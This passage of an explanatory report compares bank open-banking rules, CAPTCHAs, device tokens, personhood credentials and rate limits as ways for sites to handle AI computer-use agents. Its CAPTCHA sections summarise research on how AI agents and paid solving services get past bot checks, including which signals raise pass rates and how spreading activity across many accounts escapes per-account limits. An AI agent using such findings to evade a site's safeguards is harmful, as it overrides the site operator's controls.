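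Companies can still apply much of what they learned from software robots to AI agents. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* describes agents that use stored credentials to log in to a supplier's website and a desktop program every night. Microsoft has also begun to give agents separate accounts in Windows. SAP (2026) limits its own agents to a subset of the permissions held by the user who delegates the task. This prevents an agent from gaining permissions the user lacks, but even half of a senior manager's permissions may be far more than the task requires.

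### When the account belongs to someone else

Most of the conditions that made RPA manageable are missing when a consumer's agent uses a shop's website. O2 could create an account for its robot and decide what that account could open. A shopper can't do that unless the shop offers restricted accounts, so the agent uses the shopper's login, an arrangement that companies learned to avoid. If something looks wrong, the shop's security team has no colleague to question. Shops also can't control agents through licensing, because they don't charge customers per seat.

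The parties' interests also differ. O2 wanted its robots to succeed, and it paid for the extra iPhones when they failed. A shop may not want the agent, for example because the agent skips its advertisements. The shop may also have to handle the returns when the agent orders the wrong thing.

A company's robot can be in a similar position when it operates outside the company's own systems. If it logs in to a supplier's website, the supplier has at least issued the account and can set terms for its use. By contrast, the businesses that collected bank data by logging in as the customer often had no account of their own or agreement with the bank.

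## Bank screen scraping and the move to open banking

Those businesses used screen scraping, which means copying data out of pages made for people. A customer who wants a budgeting app to show several accounts in one place gives the app the username and password for each bank. The app logs in as the customer and copies the balances and transactions, often again every night. Many apps leave this work to a data aggregator such as Plaid, a company that connects apps to thousands of banks. Some payment services also used the customer's login to set up payments. For example, the German service Sofort logged in to the buyer's bank during an online purchase and filled in a transfer to the shop.

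A scraper is in much the same position as a computer-use agent working in its user's account, except that it follows a fixed script. Europe and the United States have both tried to move scraping traffic to APIs. Europe went further by requiring banks to give outside software access and requiring that software to identify itself.

### What the bank can't do

When a visitor enters the right password, the bank normally treats that visitor as the customer. If the visitor is really a budgeting app, the bank loses most of the control it would have over an API:

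- It can't reliably tell the app from the customer. Thousands of logins from one data-centre address may reveal an aggregator, but not which app asked for the data.
- It can't limit what the app sees or does. An app that needs only a current-account balance can also open the mortgage and the savings, and perhaps set up a payment.
- It can't cut off one app. If the customer changes the password, every app loses access at once. If the bank blocks an aggregator's address, it cuts off all the apps that rely on that aggregator.
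- It can't easily work out who is liable. If money disappears, the log shows a valid login, which could belong to the customer, the app or a thief who stole the app's stored passwords.

Banks tried to stop scraping. German banks' terms barred customers from entering their PINs and one-time codes on other companies' sites, but in 2016 Germany's competition authority found that these terms unlawfully shut out services like Sofort. In late 2019 the American bank PNC tightened its security, and many customers could no longer link their accounts to the payment app Venmo, which connected through Plaid. PNC said it was protecting account numbers that aggregators stored. It also pointed customers to Zelle, a rival payment service that it part-owns, so its security reasons were hard to separate from its commercial ones.

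Customers also complained about the scrapers. In 2021 Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle a class action alleging that it collected more data than apps needed, through login screens that looked like the banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

### Licences and certificates in Europe

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, sets rules for both banks and the firms that read payment accounts or start payments for customers. These firms need authorisation or registration from a national regulator, and insurance against claims. In return, a bank must give these firms access to the account when the customer agrees, and can't require a contract first. Disputes over phone agents in China have produced the opposite approach, double authorisation, under which an agent needs the app's consent as well as the user's.

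The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), most of which took effect in September 2019. Article 30 requires every bank with online payment accounts to offer at least one interface where outside firms "are able to identify themselves". Article 31 lets the bank either build a dedicated interface, in practice an API, or adapt its customer pages so that firms can identify themselves there.

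Firms identify themselves with certificates, which Article 34 requires. A typical connection to a dedicated interface works like this:

1. A certificate company under government supervision checks that the firm has a licence. It then issues a certificate with the firm's name, its authorisation number, its regulator and its permitted roles, such as reading account information.
2. The firm's server presents the certificate when it connects to the bank, and proves with a secret key that the certificate is its own.
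3. The bank checks that the certificate is genuine, current and valid for what the firm wants to do.
4. The customer logs in with the bank, usually on its website or in its app, and the bank gives the firm access to the accounts the customer has chosen.

A certificate identifies a program much as an API key does, but the bank doesn't issue the certificate, so it can't keep a competitor out by refusing one. PSD2 still lets the bank block a firm over unauthorised or fraudulent access, but the bank must have "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" and report the block to its regulator.

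Once a bank knows which firm is connecting, it can apply the other usual controls. The firm may read only the accounts that the customer has designated. Article 36 of the regulation also sets a rate limit. A firm may fetch account information whenever the customer actively requests it, but otherwise "no more than four times in a 24-hour period" unless the bank and the customer agree to more.

PSD2 also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments that went through an outside service, normally by the end of the business day after the customer reports them. The bank must do this even if it and the service still disagree about who was at fault. If the service was at fault, it must then compensate the bank.

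### When the bank's interface fails

A bank could have obeyed these rules by building an API that barely worked. Article 32 therefore requires a dedicated interface to offer "at all times the same level of availability and performance" as the bank's own customer pages. The bank must publish quarterly statistics on both, and it may not create obstacles for outside firms.

Article 33 adds a fallback. If five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds, a firm may presume that the interface is down. It can then use the customer pages "until the dedicated interface is restored". This resembles the old screen scraping, but the firm must identify itself to the bank, take only the data its service needs, log what it accesses and justify its use of the pages if the regulator asks.

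The fallback shows that software can identify itself while using pages made for people. Engineers are now working on a similar method for web agents that uses cryptographic signatures instead of bank certificates. But identification does not limit what the pages show. A firm that needs one balance may still load a page that shows five, so limiting its access depends on its own restraint and on the regulator reading its logs.

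Banks disliked having to support two means of access, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the technical standards, opposed the fallback in 2017. It argued that the extra system would be expensive and might fail at the same time as the first. Financial-technology firms replied that a bank could put them out of business by neglecting the API if they had no other access. The Commission kept the fallback but allowed exemptions.

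To qualify for the exemption, a bank must meet four conditions, which the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on the conditions to be met to benefit from an exemption* explain in detail. The interface must meet the performance rules, be designed and tested to the satisfaction of outside firms, and have been widely used for at least three months, and the bank must fix any faults without undue delay. If the bank fails to meet the performance or repair condition for more than two consecutive weeks, the regulator must withdraw the exemption. The bank then has at most two months to provide the fallback. This gives banks a reason to maintain the interface even though their competitors use it.

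### How far the traffic has moved

Britain adopted the European rules before it left the EU, and in 2017 its competition authority also ordered the nine largest banks to build APIs to a common standard. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, the body that ran the scheme, counted 66.8 million API calls in 2018 and nearly 6 billion in 2020. These counts don't measure how much scraping the APIs replaced, since one budgeting app can make many calls for the same customer in a day.

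In the United States, the Financial Data Exchange, an industry group that maintains an API standard, reported about 12 million customer connections through its standard in late 2020 and 114 million in 2025. But password-based scraping "remains prevalent", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law-firm analysis. Cost is one reason; the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that APIs are most common at larger banks and that smaller banks may find them relatively expensive to build and maintain.

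Neither country's totals show how often connections fail, but complaints from European firms describe some of the problems. Some banks made customers prove their identity twice for a single payment. Others sent them to a web page to type a password even though the bank's own app accepted a fingerprint. In 2020 the EBA listed practices it considered unlawful obstacles, and in February 2021 it told national regulators to act by the end of April against banks that still used them.

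Under the original rules, customers had to prove their identity to the bank again at least every 90 days to keep an account-reading service connected. Firms also complained that many people didn't bother, so working connections lapsed. A 2022 amendment lengthened the period to 180 days. The check protects people who have forgotten which apps can read their accounts, but it puts outside services at a disadvantage against the bank's own app.

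### The successor to PSD2

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a third directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will apply directly in every member state. Most of the rules on open banking, the general name for this kind of customer-approved access, are going into the regulation. The Commission's 2023 proposal would require almost all banks to have a dedicated interface but would no longer require them to maintain a permanent fallback. If the interface failed and the bank offered no effective alternative, a firm could ask the regulator for permission to use the customer pages. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard where they could see each firm's access and withdraw it from one firm at a time, which is impossible when firms share the customer's password.

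Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement in November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). The agreed texts came out on April 23, 2026. The Council adopted both on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The package then still needed Parliament's final approval and publication in the EU's Official Journal. It enters into force 20 days after publication, and according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the PSR applies 21 months after that. PSD2 and its fallback will therefore govern European banks until at least autumn 2028.

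### The American rule and the fight over fees

Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, requires financial companies to give consumers electronic information about their accounts, under rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes. The bureau did not finish those rules until October 2024.

The 2024 rule applied to credit cards and most everyday bank accounts, and exempted banks with less than $850 million in assets. The other banks had to provide 24 months of transactions for free through an interface for outside developers. That interface had to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month and could not rely on the customer's password. Outside firms could collect only the data "reasonably necessary" for the service, and needed new consent after a year to continue.

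The US rule resembled the European system in some ways, but the United States had no national licence or certificate for outside firms. The rule left more of the checking to the banks, which could refuse access over specific security risks. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the rule did not change how liability was allocated, so existing law still covered fraud losses.

Forcht Bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority. The CFPB's new leadership later agreed, and in May 2025 asked the court to throw out the rule. The Financial Technology Association, an industry group, joined the case to defend the rule.

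In July 2025, JPMorgan Chase told aggregators that it planned to charge for customer data. The CFPB, which had planned to abandon the rule, then said it would rewrite it instead. In September, JPMorgan and Plaid signed an agreement that included fees but did not publish the amounts. On October 29, Judge Danny Reeves in Kentucky ruled that the banks were likely to win and delayed the rule's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*. The court also barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule.

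By June 2026 the bureau reportedly planned to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. It sent its new proposal to the White House for review that summer, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported in August, before the text was public. Experts expect another lawsuit, from either the banks or the financial-technology firms depending on how the fees work, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*.

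The 2024 rule is still on the books, and Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state officials might try to enforce the rule. New York legislators have proposed their own version, which would ban fees and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would bar banks from blocking scraping for customers who had not opted out. Aggregators would have to explain the risks and let customers opt out.

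For now, private contracts cover much of what the rule would have settled. Banks and aggregators negotiate liability, security, audits and fees, much as any platform does with the developers who use its API. A large aggregator can bargain with JPMorgan, but a small budgeting app has little choice except to go through an aggregator and accept its terms.

### Identification in exchange for access

Under the European system, outside firms give up the ability to pass as the customer and accept a licence, a certificate and limits on the data they take. In return, banks can't refuse them access. Firms need that right because identifying themselves makes them easier to block, and banks need firms to identify themselves because they can't protect customers if they must admit unidentified software.

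Banks object most to the cost of the interfaces they have to build and secure for competitors to use, and American banks want those competitors to contribute. The American Bankers Association and Akoya, a data network that large banks partly own, support fees. Akoya told the CFPB that fees would "promote investment in expensive open banking infrastructure", according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*. Financial-technology firms reply that the data belongs to the customer and that fees would let banks price competitors out of the market.

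JPMorgan's case has some merit. According to an internal memo that CNBC reported in July 2025, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June, and customers initiated only 13% of them. Most were background updates. But JPMorgan also reportedly planned its highest fees for payments companies, whose transfers compete with its card business, and the number of requests doesn't explain that. Europe limits background updates to four a day, which reduces the load without letting the bank set a price. A free allowance with fees for requests beyond it could have a similar effect, but only if the allowance covers ordinary use and the fees stay close to the bank's costs.

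Banks also worry about fraud. They say wider access gives thieves more places to steal data, and that customers will blame the bank for another company's mistake. Supporters of open banking answer that scraping is worse, because it leaves passwords on other companies' servers. That is a good argument for APIs over scraping, but it doesn't settle who should pay for fraud that happens through an API. Europe's refund rule settles this for payments, though a bank can still lose money if the service responsible goes bankrupt and its insurance doesn't cover the loss.

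Financial-technology firms object that a right of access is little use if the bank controls how well it works. The European complaints support this. The fallback was meant to address the problem, but the Commission's proposal for the successor regulation would rely more on regulators instead. That would save banks money, but an app that can't reach its customers' accounts may lose those customers before a regulator responds. PSD2 also guarantees access only to payment accounts, so firms that want to show savings or investments may still have to scrape or make a separate deal.

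An AI agent that logs in to a bank with its user's password brings back the problems of scraping, and neither European nor US rules deal with it clearly. In Europe, a company that collects account data on its own servers generally needs a licence. It is less clear whether the maker of an agent needs one if the agent runs on the customer's laptop and reads the bank's page there. In the United States, the CFPB is considering who may act as a consumer's representative as part of its rewrite. The answer may determine whether a bank has to admit an agent provider.

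Scrapers also had practical reasons to accept the European bargain. A new page design could break their scripts, and from 2019 European banks had to ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a tap on a phone, so a stored password was often not enough. An agent handles a new page design better than a script does, and a user who is present can approve the login. The agent's provider therefore has less to gain from applying for a licence, unless banks or regulators make unidentified access harder.

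## CAPTCHAs and the attempt to tell people from programs

European banks can require visiting software to present a certificate because the law created one for licensed firms. Most websites have no such system, so they test their visitors. For more than twenty years the usual test has been the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Programs now pass many versions. Newer checks are based on the visitor's browser, device or credentials, but an agent working for a real customer may have access to all three.

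### A gate made from an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school for computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used this story in *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper that set out the theory, to show why a site might want to admit only people. In *Mandatory human participation*, Xu, Lipton and colleagues (2003) described a similar scheme as a way to ask "are you human?" instead of "who are you?".

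Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA by two conditions. First, at least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β, where both numbers are close to 1. Second, any program that passes with a probability above some lower number η must also solve a hard problem in artificial intelligence. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and researchers agree that a solution would be difficult to find. The test's code is public, and only the random choice of puzzle is secret. Breaking a CAPTCHA therefore requires a scientific advance, much as breaking some encryption requires a faster way to factor large numbers.

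Cryptographers can lengthen an encryption key as computers improve, but CAPTCHA designers have no equivalent way to strengthen a distorted word. Von Ahn and colleagues suggested repeating the test, because a program that passes 10% of the time will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time. They noted that many AI researchers expected programs to solve every such problem eventually. This worried them less than it would worry a cryptographer, because a sign-up form needs protection only at the moment someone signs up, and the site can switch to a new puzzle once programs can solve the old one. The approach works as long as someone can find another task that people do easily and programs can't.

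### From distorted words to risk scores

The first CAPTCHAs tested how well a visitor could read a distorted word. Yahoo used one to stop programs that opened thousands of free email accounts a minute. People were clearly better at this reading task than programs until neural networks learned to do it. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks on text CAPTCHAs with success rates above 94%.

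Sites then turned to photographs. In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the visitor ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot" while Google checks their browser in the background. If the check is inconclusive, the visitor must also pick out certain squares in a grid, such as every square that contains a traffic light. The grid tests object recognition, but many visitors pass the background check and never see it.

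*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), by Andrew Searles and colleagues, compared people with programs on tests used by popular websites. The researchers had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and took the programs' results from published attacks. People were 50% to 85% accurate, depending on the type, and programs 85% to 100%, so a wrong answer had become poor evidence that the visitor was a program. Programs were also faster on every type except Google's image grid, where both took about 18 seconds. The comparison is rough, because the two groups did not face the same puzzles, and for distorted text the researchers judged people's accuracy by how often participants agreed with each other.

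In 2024 Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported solving 100% of reCAPTCHA v2's image puzzles with a program, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. The program had to solve about as many puzzles as a person before Google let it through. The researchers also found evidence that Google relied heavily on the visitor's cookies and browsing history.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit from 0.0 to 1.0 without showing a puzzle, using signals about the browser and the visitor's behaviour that it collects in the background. The site decides what to do with low scores, and the default threshold is 0.5. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of four leading bot defences on the front pages of 35,786 popular sites. About 67% of the installations were reCAPTCHA v3, and 25% were v2.

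Researchers built seven test pages and tried commercial solving services and AI agents on them. The services passed the puzzle-based tests 100% of the time but averaged only 23% against Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a score. Google was much more likely to accept an AI agent's visit when the browser had an established Google account. Cloudflare's Turnstile, a mostly puzzle-free test, was more sensitive to how the agent controlled the browser. Google's score is therefore closer to a check of the visitor's reputation than a test of whether the visitor is human, and an agent running in its user's own browser starts with that user's reputation.

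### What general-purpose agents can solve

Some programs are built to beat one test, while agents encounter CAPTCHAs in the middle of other tasks, such as buying groceries. *Open CaptchaWorld*, a 2025 benchmark with 225 puzzles of 20 types, was an early attempt to measure how well such agents solve them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%.

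Late that year, Roundtable, a company that sells a bot-detection product competing with CAPTCHAs, ran 75 trials of AI agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page. The agents could attempt several puzzles in each trial. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5, which often ran out of time.

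The 2026 results depend on the puzzle as much as on the model. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that leading models solved one older type of puzzle every time and a harder one 80% to 90% of the time. They then designed 27 new types, on which people scored 98.8% and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 5.9%. The gap is partly due to how they chose the puzzles, since they kept a type only if a fast Google model solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90% of a sample.

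New puzzles may not stay hard once someone trains a model on them. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small open model solved 11.4% of the test puzzles before training on similar ones and 71.7% afterward. The three commercial models tested solved between 49.4% and 69.2%, and two people who attempted the same 4,000 puzzles averaged 94.1%.

Repeating the test would not help much with a gap that size. If a site required five correct answers in a row, the trained model would pass about 19% of the time (0.717^5), and the site would turn away about 26% of people (1 − 0.941^5). A longer test with a lower pass mark would separate people from the model better, but few customers would complete twenty puzzles for a small purchase.

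Better software around an older model also raises the score. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports 46.8% on the original Open CaptchaWorld puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across three models, its set-up scored 21 to 26 percentage points higher than a general-purpose browser agent using the same model.

Agents do much worse when a site checks how they reached the answer. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *HLL*, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of puzzles on uncluttered pages. On the eight puzzle types where the researchers could also check clicks and drags, its score fell from 88% to 24% when this check was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with the check, at 45%. Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy argue in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that agents reach the same answers as people by measurably different processes. Detection by typing and pointer movement relies on the same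 idea.

Reports on how well the newest models solve CAPTCHAs are mixed. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) describes GPT-6 clearing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs with tasks such as parking a car. The same month, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relayed an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models trying to find the odd shape out and going over the same images until the puzzle expired. A failure like that can stop an agent from completing a single errand, but someone running thousands of automated visits needs only some of them to succeed.

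### The price of a solved puzzle

A program that can't solve a CAPTCHA can still get past it, because its operator can buy the answer. Solving services pass puzzles to low-paid workers, and increasingly to AI models. The seven services that Ousat and colleagues list charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand puzzles. The most popular, 2Captcha, has about 1.2 million users a month.

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic, with sites setting a task that is easy for a person but expensive to automate. Paid solving reduced that expense to a small, predictable charge per visit. Whether the charge deters anyone depends on how much a visit is worth to them.

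If solving CAPTCHAs costs $2 per thousand, each visit costs 0.2 cents. A spammer who earns an average of 0.05 cents per comment would spend $2,000 to post a million comments and earn only $500, so the CAPTCHA is a deterrent. It would hardly affect a ticket tout who makes $30 on each resold seat. Even if only one visit in a thousand produces a ticket, the tout expects to make 3 cents a visit, 15 times the cost of solving the CAPTCHA. More generally, if a share *p* of visits succeed and each success is worth *v*, a CAPTCHA deters only when *p* × *v* is less than the price of solving it.

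A CAPTCHA works somewhat like a loose rate limit. It hurts people who make huge numbers of visits that are each worth almost nothing, but it does little against an agent that places one grocery order a week, especially since the user can solve the puzzle by hand.

Harder puzzles can raise an attacker's costs only up to the price of hiring people to solve them. Liu and colleagues spent $3,122 running GPT-5.2 on their new puzzles and argue that such costs would ruin an attacker. But people solved the puzzles in 31 seconds on average, which at $2 an hour is less than 2 cents of labour per puzzle, so an attacker would hire people instead. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, says they remain effective, partly because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down, which is a more modest aim than keeping programs out.

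### The burden on people

CAPTCHAs take up ordinary visitors' time. In the 2023 comparison, average solving times ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the type of CAPTCHA. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA v2, concluded that sites should stop using it and similar tests.

CAPTCHAs are a barrier for some disabled people. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail a puzzle based on colours. Sites can't describe a grid of photographs to a blind person's screen reader without also giving programs the answer, so many offer a recording of distorted speech instead. When Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender tested such recordings with blind participants in 2009, fewer than half of the answers were right. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither the photographs nor the recordings. Programs can now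 solve the audio versions too.

Making CAPTCHAs harder for agents may make them even less accessible to disabled users. Liu and colleagues' new puzzles require users to judge shadows, follow moving objects and drag pieces into place. The researchers accept that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled users disproportionately. A blind customer might want a computer-use agent because a shop's pages work badly with a screen reader, and a CAPTCHA that stops the agent then shuts out the customer too.

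### Tokens that vouch for a device

Privacy Pass began in 2017 as a way to spare people repeated puzzles. A visitor who solved one CAPTCHA received a batch of anonymous tokens to use on later visits to sites that Cloudflare protected. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published a general version in 2024.

Apple's version, private access tokens, came out in 2022 with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura, and needs no puzzle. It relies on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about a device, program or person that another party can check:

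1. The site asks the visitor's device for a token.
2. The device contacts Apple, which checks that it is a genuine Apple device with an account in good standing and that it isn't requesting tokens unusually fast.
3. Apple passes the request to an issuer, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which signs the token without seeing its contents.
4. The device gives the signed token to the site, which checks the signature.

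The third step uses a blind signature. In simplified form, the device takes its token *t*, picks a random number *r* and sends *t* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs this by raising it to a secret power *d*, chosen so that the result is *t*^*d* × *r*. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large number.) The device divides by *r* and keeps *t*^*d*, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. Apple can identify the device but not the site it is visiting, and the site can verify the token without identifying the device.

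Cloudflare's Turnstile accepts these tokens. In 2023, Google proposed a related system for Chrome, Web Environment Integrity, but dropped it that November. Critics feared that sites would use it to block any browser or operating system that large companies hadn't approved.

A private access token shows a site that a visit comes from a genuine device. That helps against a cloud agent on a virtual machine, which has no such device unless its provider runs real Macs in a data centre. But when an agent clicks in Safari on its user's own Mac, the site gets a valid token.

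### Credentials that vouch for a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to vouch for the person instead. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is real and has not already enrolled, for example by looking at a passport or tax number. It then gives the person a digital credential. To use a site, the person proves they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.

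The proposal's two basic requirements are that each issuer gives a person at most one credential and that nobody can link the person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer work together. Each site sees only a pseudonym specific to that site. Someone banned from a site for abuse can't use the same credential to open a new account there. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so a person could hold a few credentials but not thousands.

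The system relies on software being unable to enrol in person or forge the cryptography, so better AI doesn't make it less effective, as it does with puzzles. The main risks come from people and institutions. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so sites that demanded credentials could exclude them. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. People could also rent out their credentials, and Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms" that verify accounts and hand them to AI systems, much as solving services sell answers to CAPTCHAs. But a worker who can solve thousands of puzzles has only one credential from each issuer to rent.

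The largest deployment of a similar idea is World ID, from a company Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It enrols people by scanning their irises and had verified about 12 million by May 2025, when it opened in the United States. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have restricted its data collection, some only temporarily. They also cite British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's digital identity wallet as related projects. EU law requires every member state to offer such a wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet lets people prove a single fact, such as their age, without giving their name, but does not by itself limit each person to one account on a site.

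### A real person and that person's agent

OpenAI trained Operator, an early computer-use agent launched in January 2025, to hand control to the user at a CAPTCHA. Once the user solved the puzzle, the agent resumed its task. The CAPTCHA correctly confirmed that a person was present, but it did not prevent a program from using the site afterwards.

Device tokens and personhood credentials leave the same gap, because the check happens before the clicks. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who signs up to a dating site with a personhood credential and then lets an AI run the account. They expect the site to struggle to notice, and suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours.

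A site could check more often that a person is present, but requiring a fingerprint for every click would make the site unbearable to use. People who see constant prompts also tend to approve them without reading.

How much a site would gain from such a credential depends on what it is trying to protect. A ticket seller's cap on seats per customer already applies to an agent using the customer's account, and tying the cap to a credential would also stop a tout from using thousands of accounts to get round it. The same goes for limits on votes and free trials. A publisher that needs people to see its advertisements would gain much less, as would a dating site that wants its members to write their own messages.

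Adler and colleagues count delegation among the benefits of their system, because an agent could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person. If the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend the credential, though that would also punish the owner. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed anonymous credentials that would let sites limit how much an agent does without learning whose it is. Such a credential can restore a rate limit that an agent would otherwise escape, but a site that wants to treat agents differently from people still has to know which is clicking. An agent can identify itself, for example with a cryptographic signature that names its provider. If it doesn't, the site has to look for clues in the visitor's behavior.

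## Limits on speed and the detection of agents by behaviour

Speed is the simplest clue that a visitor is a program, and it exposed the robot at Telefónica O2. But a computer-use agent has to wait for its model after each screenshot, so it is often no faster than a person. A site can instead study how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Researchers have used these habits to recognise agents with almost no mistakes, but they tested only a few dozen people, and a large shop would have to classify millions of visitors correctly.

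### How a rate limit counts requests

Many servers enforce rate limits with a method called the token bucket. (A token here is a unit of allowance, unrelated to OAuth tokens.) Each account has a bucket that holds up to *b* tokens, and the server adds *r* tokens a second until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request, usually with the error "Too Many Requests".

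An account starts any period of *t* seconds with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more, so at most *b* + *rt* requests can pass. The refill rate *r* limits the long-run pace, and the bucket size *b* limits bursts, such as a customer opening ten products in new tabs.

Suppose a shop limits each account to 100 requests a minute, using a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 100 a minute. The shop would probably count only searches and page views, because one click can trigger dozens of requests for images and scripts. An account with a full bucket can make up to 200 requests in the first minute and 100 a minute after that.

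An agent that makes one request every three seconds makes 20 a minute, and its bucket refills completely between requests. Fifty such agents on fifty accounts make 1,000 requests a minute, ten times the per-account cap, while each agent uses a fifth of that cap.

The shop could lower the cap, but a cap below 20 a minute would also stop customers who browse quickly. It could count requests by IP address instead, but hundreds of people in an office or on a mobile network can share one address. A cap on the whole site's traffic would protect the servers, but customers and agents would compete for the same capacity.

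A party with *k* accounts can make up to *k*(*b* + *rt*) requests. The shop chooses *b* and *r*, so the limit depends on how well the shop can control the number of accounts each party holds.

### Ticket limits and the number of accounts

Ticket sellers have had this problem for years. A limit of six tickets per customer is a token bucket with capacity *b* = 6 and refill rate *r* = 0, and a broker who wants more than six tickets needs more accounts.

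In 2016 the US Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act. It forbids circumventing the technical measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It also forbids people to resell tickets that they know, or should know, came from such conduct. The law covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued the Maryland ticket broker Key Investment Group under this law in August 2025. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the company and its affiliates spent nearly $57 million on at least 379,776 Ticketmaster tickets, in more than 107,265 purchases, between November 2022 and December 2023. The company also created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000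 Ticketmaster accounts between November 2020 and January 2024, according to the complaint.

Two other brokers have faced similar allegations. Elite Events, a Georgia firm, must pay $300,000 to settle, as Savannah Sicurella reported in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026). In October 2026 the government sued REPS & Co, a San Diego broker that allegedly used 1,300 accounts to buy seats for one Beyoncé concert, according to Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026).

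| Broker and concert | Accounts | Tickets | Posted limit | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Key Investment Group, Bruce Springsteen | 277 | 1,530 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Key Investment Group, Bad Bunny | 19 | 61 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Elite Events, Metallica | 75 | 277 | 6 | 3.7 |
| REPS & Co, Beyoncé | 1,300 | 7,624 | Not reported | 5.9 |

For three of the four concerts with a known limit, the average account stayed within it, just as each of the fifty agents stayed under the shop's cap. For the Springsteen concert, the average was 5.5 tickets per account, so some individual accounts must have exceeded the limit of four. The FTC doesn't explain how they did so.

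Ticketmaster's written policy tied each account to one person and forbade using several accounts to exceed a limit. To enforce it, Ticketmaster compared names, billing addresses, card numbers and IP addresses, and sometimes texted a code to the buyer's phone. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group got past all these checks.

Ticketmaster's staff did not always apply the policy as written. In February 2024, after learning of the investigation, Key Investment Group wrote to Ticketmaster under a false name and admitted to the Bad Bunny purchases. The support desk replied that the limit applied per account, so the purchases were within the guidelines as long as they used different accounts and cards.

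Accounts were also cheap, and the FTC describes flyers in which the company offered people $5 to open one. The company took in about $5.7 million more than it paid for 321,286 tickets to concerts and other shows, or nearly $18 a ticket. At that rate, six tickets bought through one account would bring in about $106 more than they cost. A check on new accounts would deter such a broker only if getting past it cost far more than $5.

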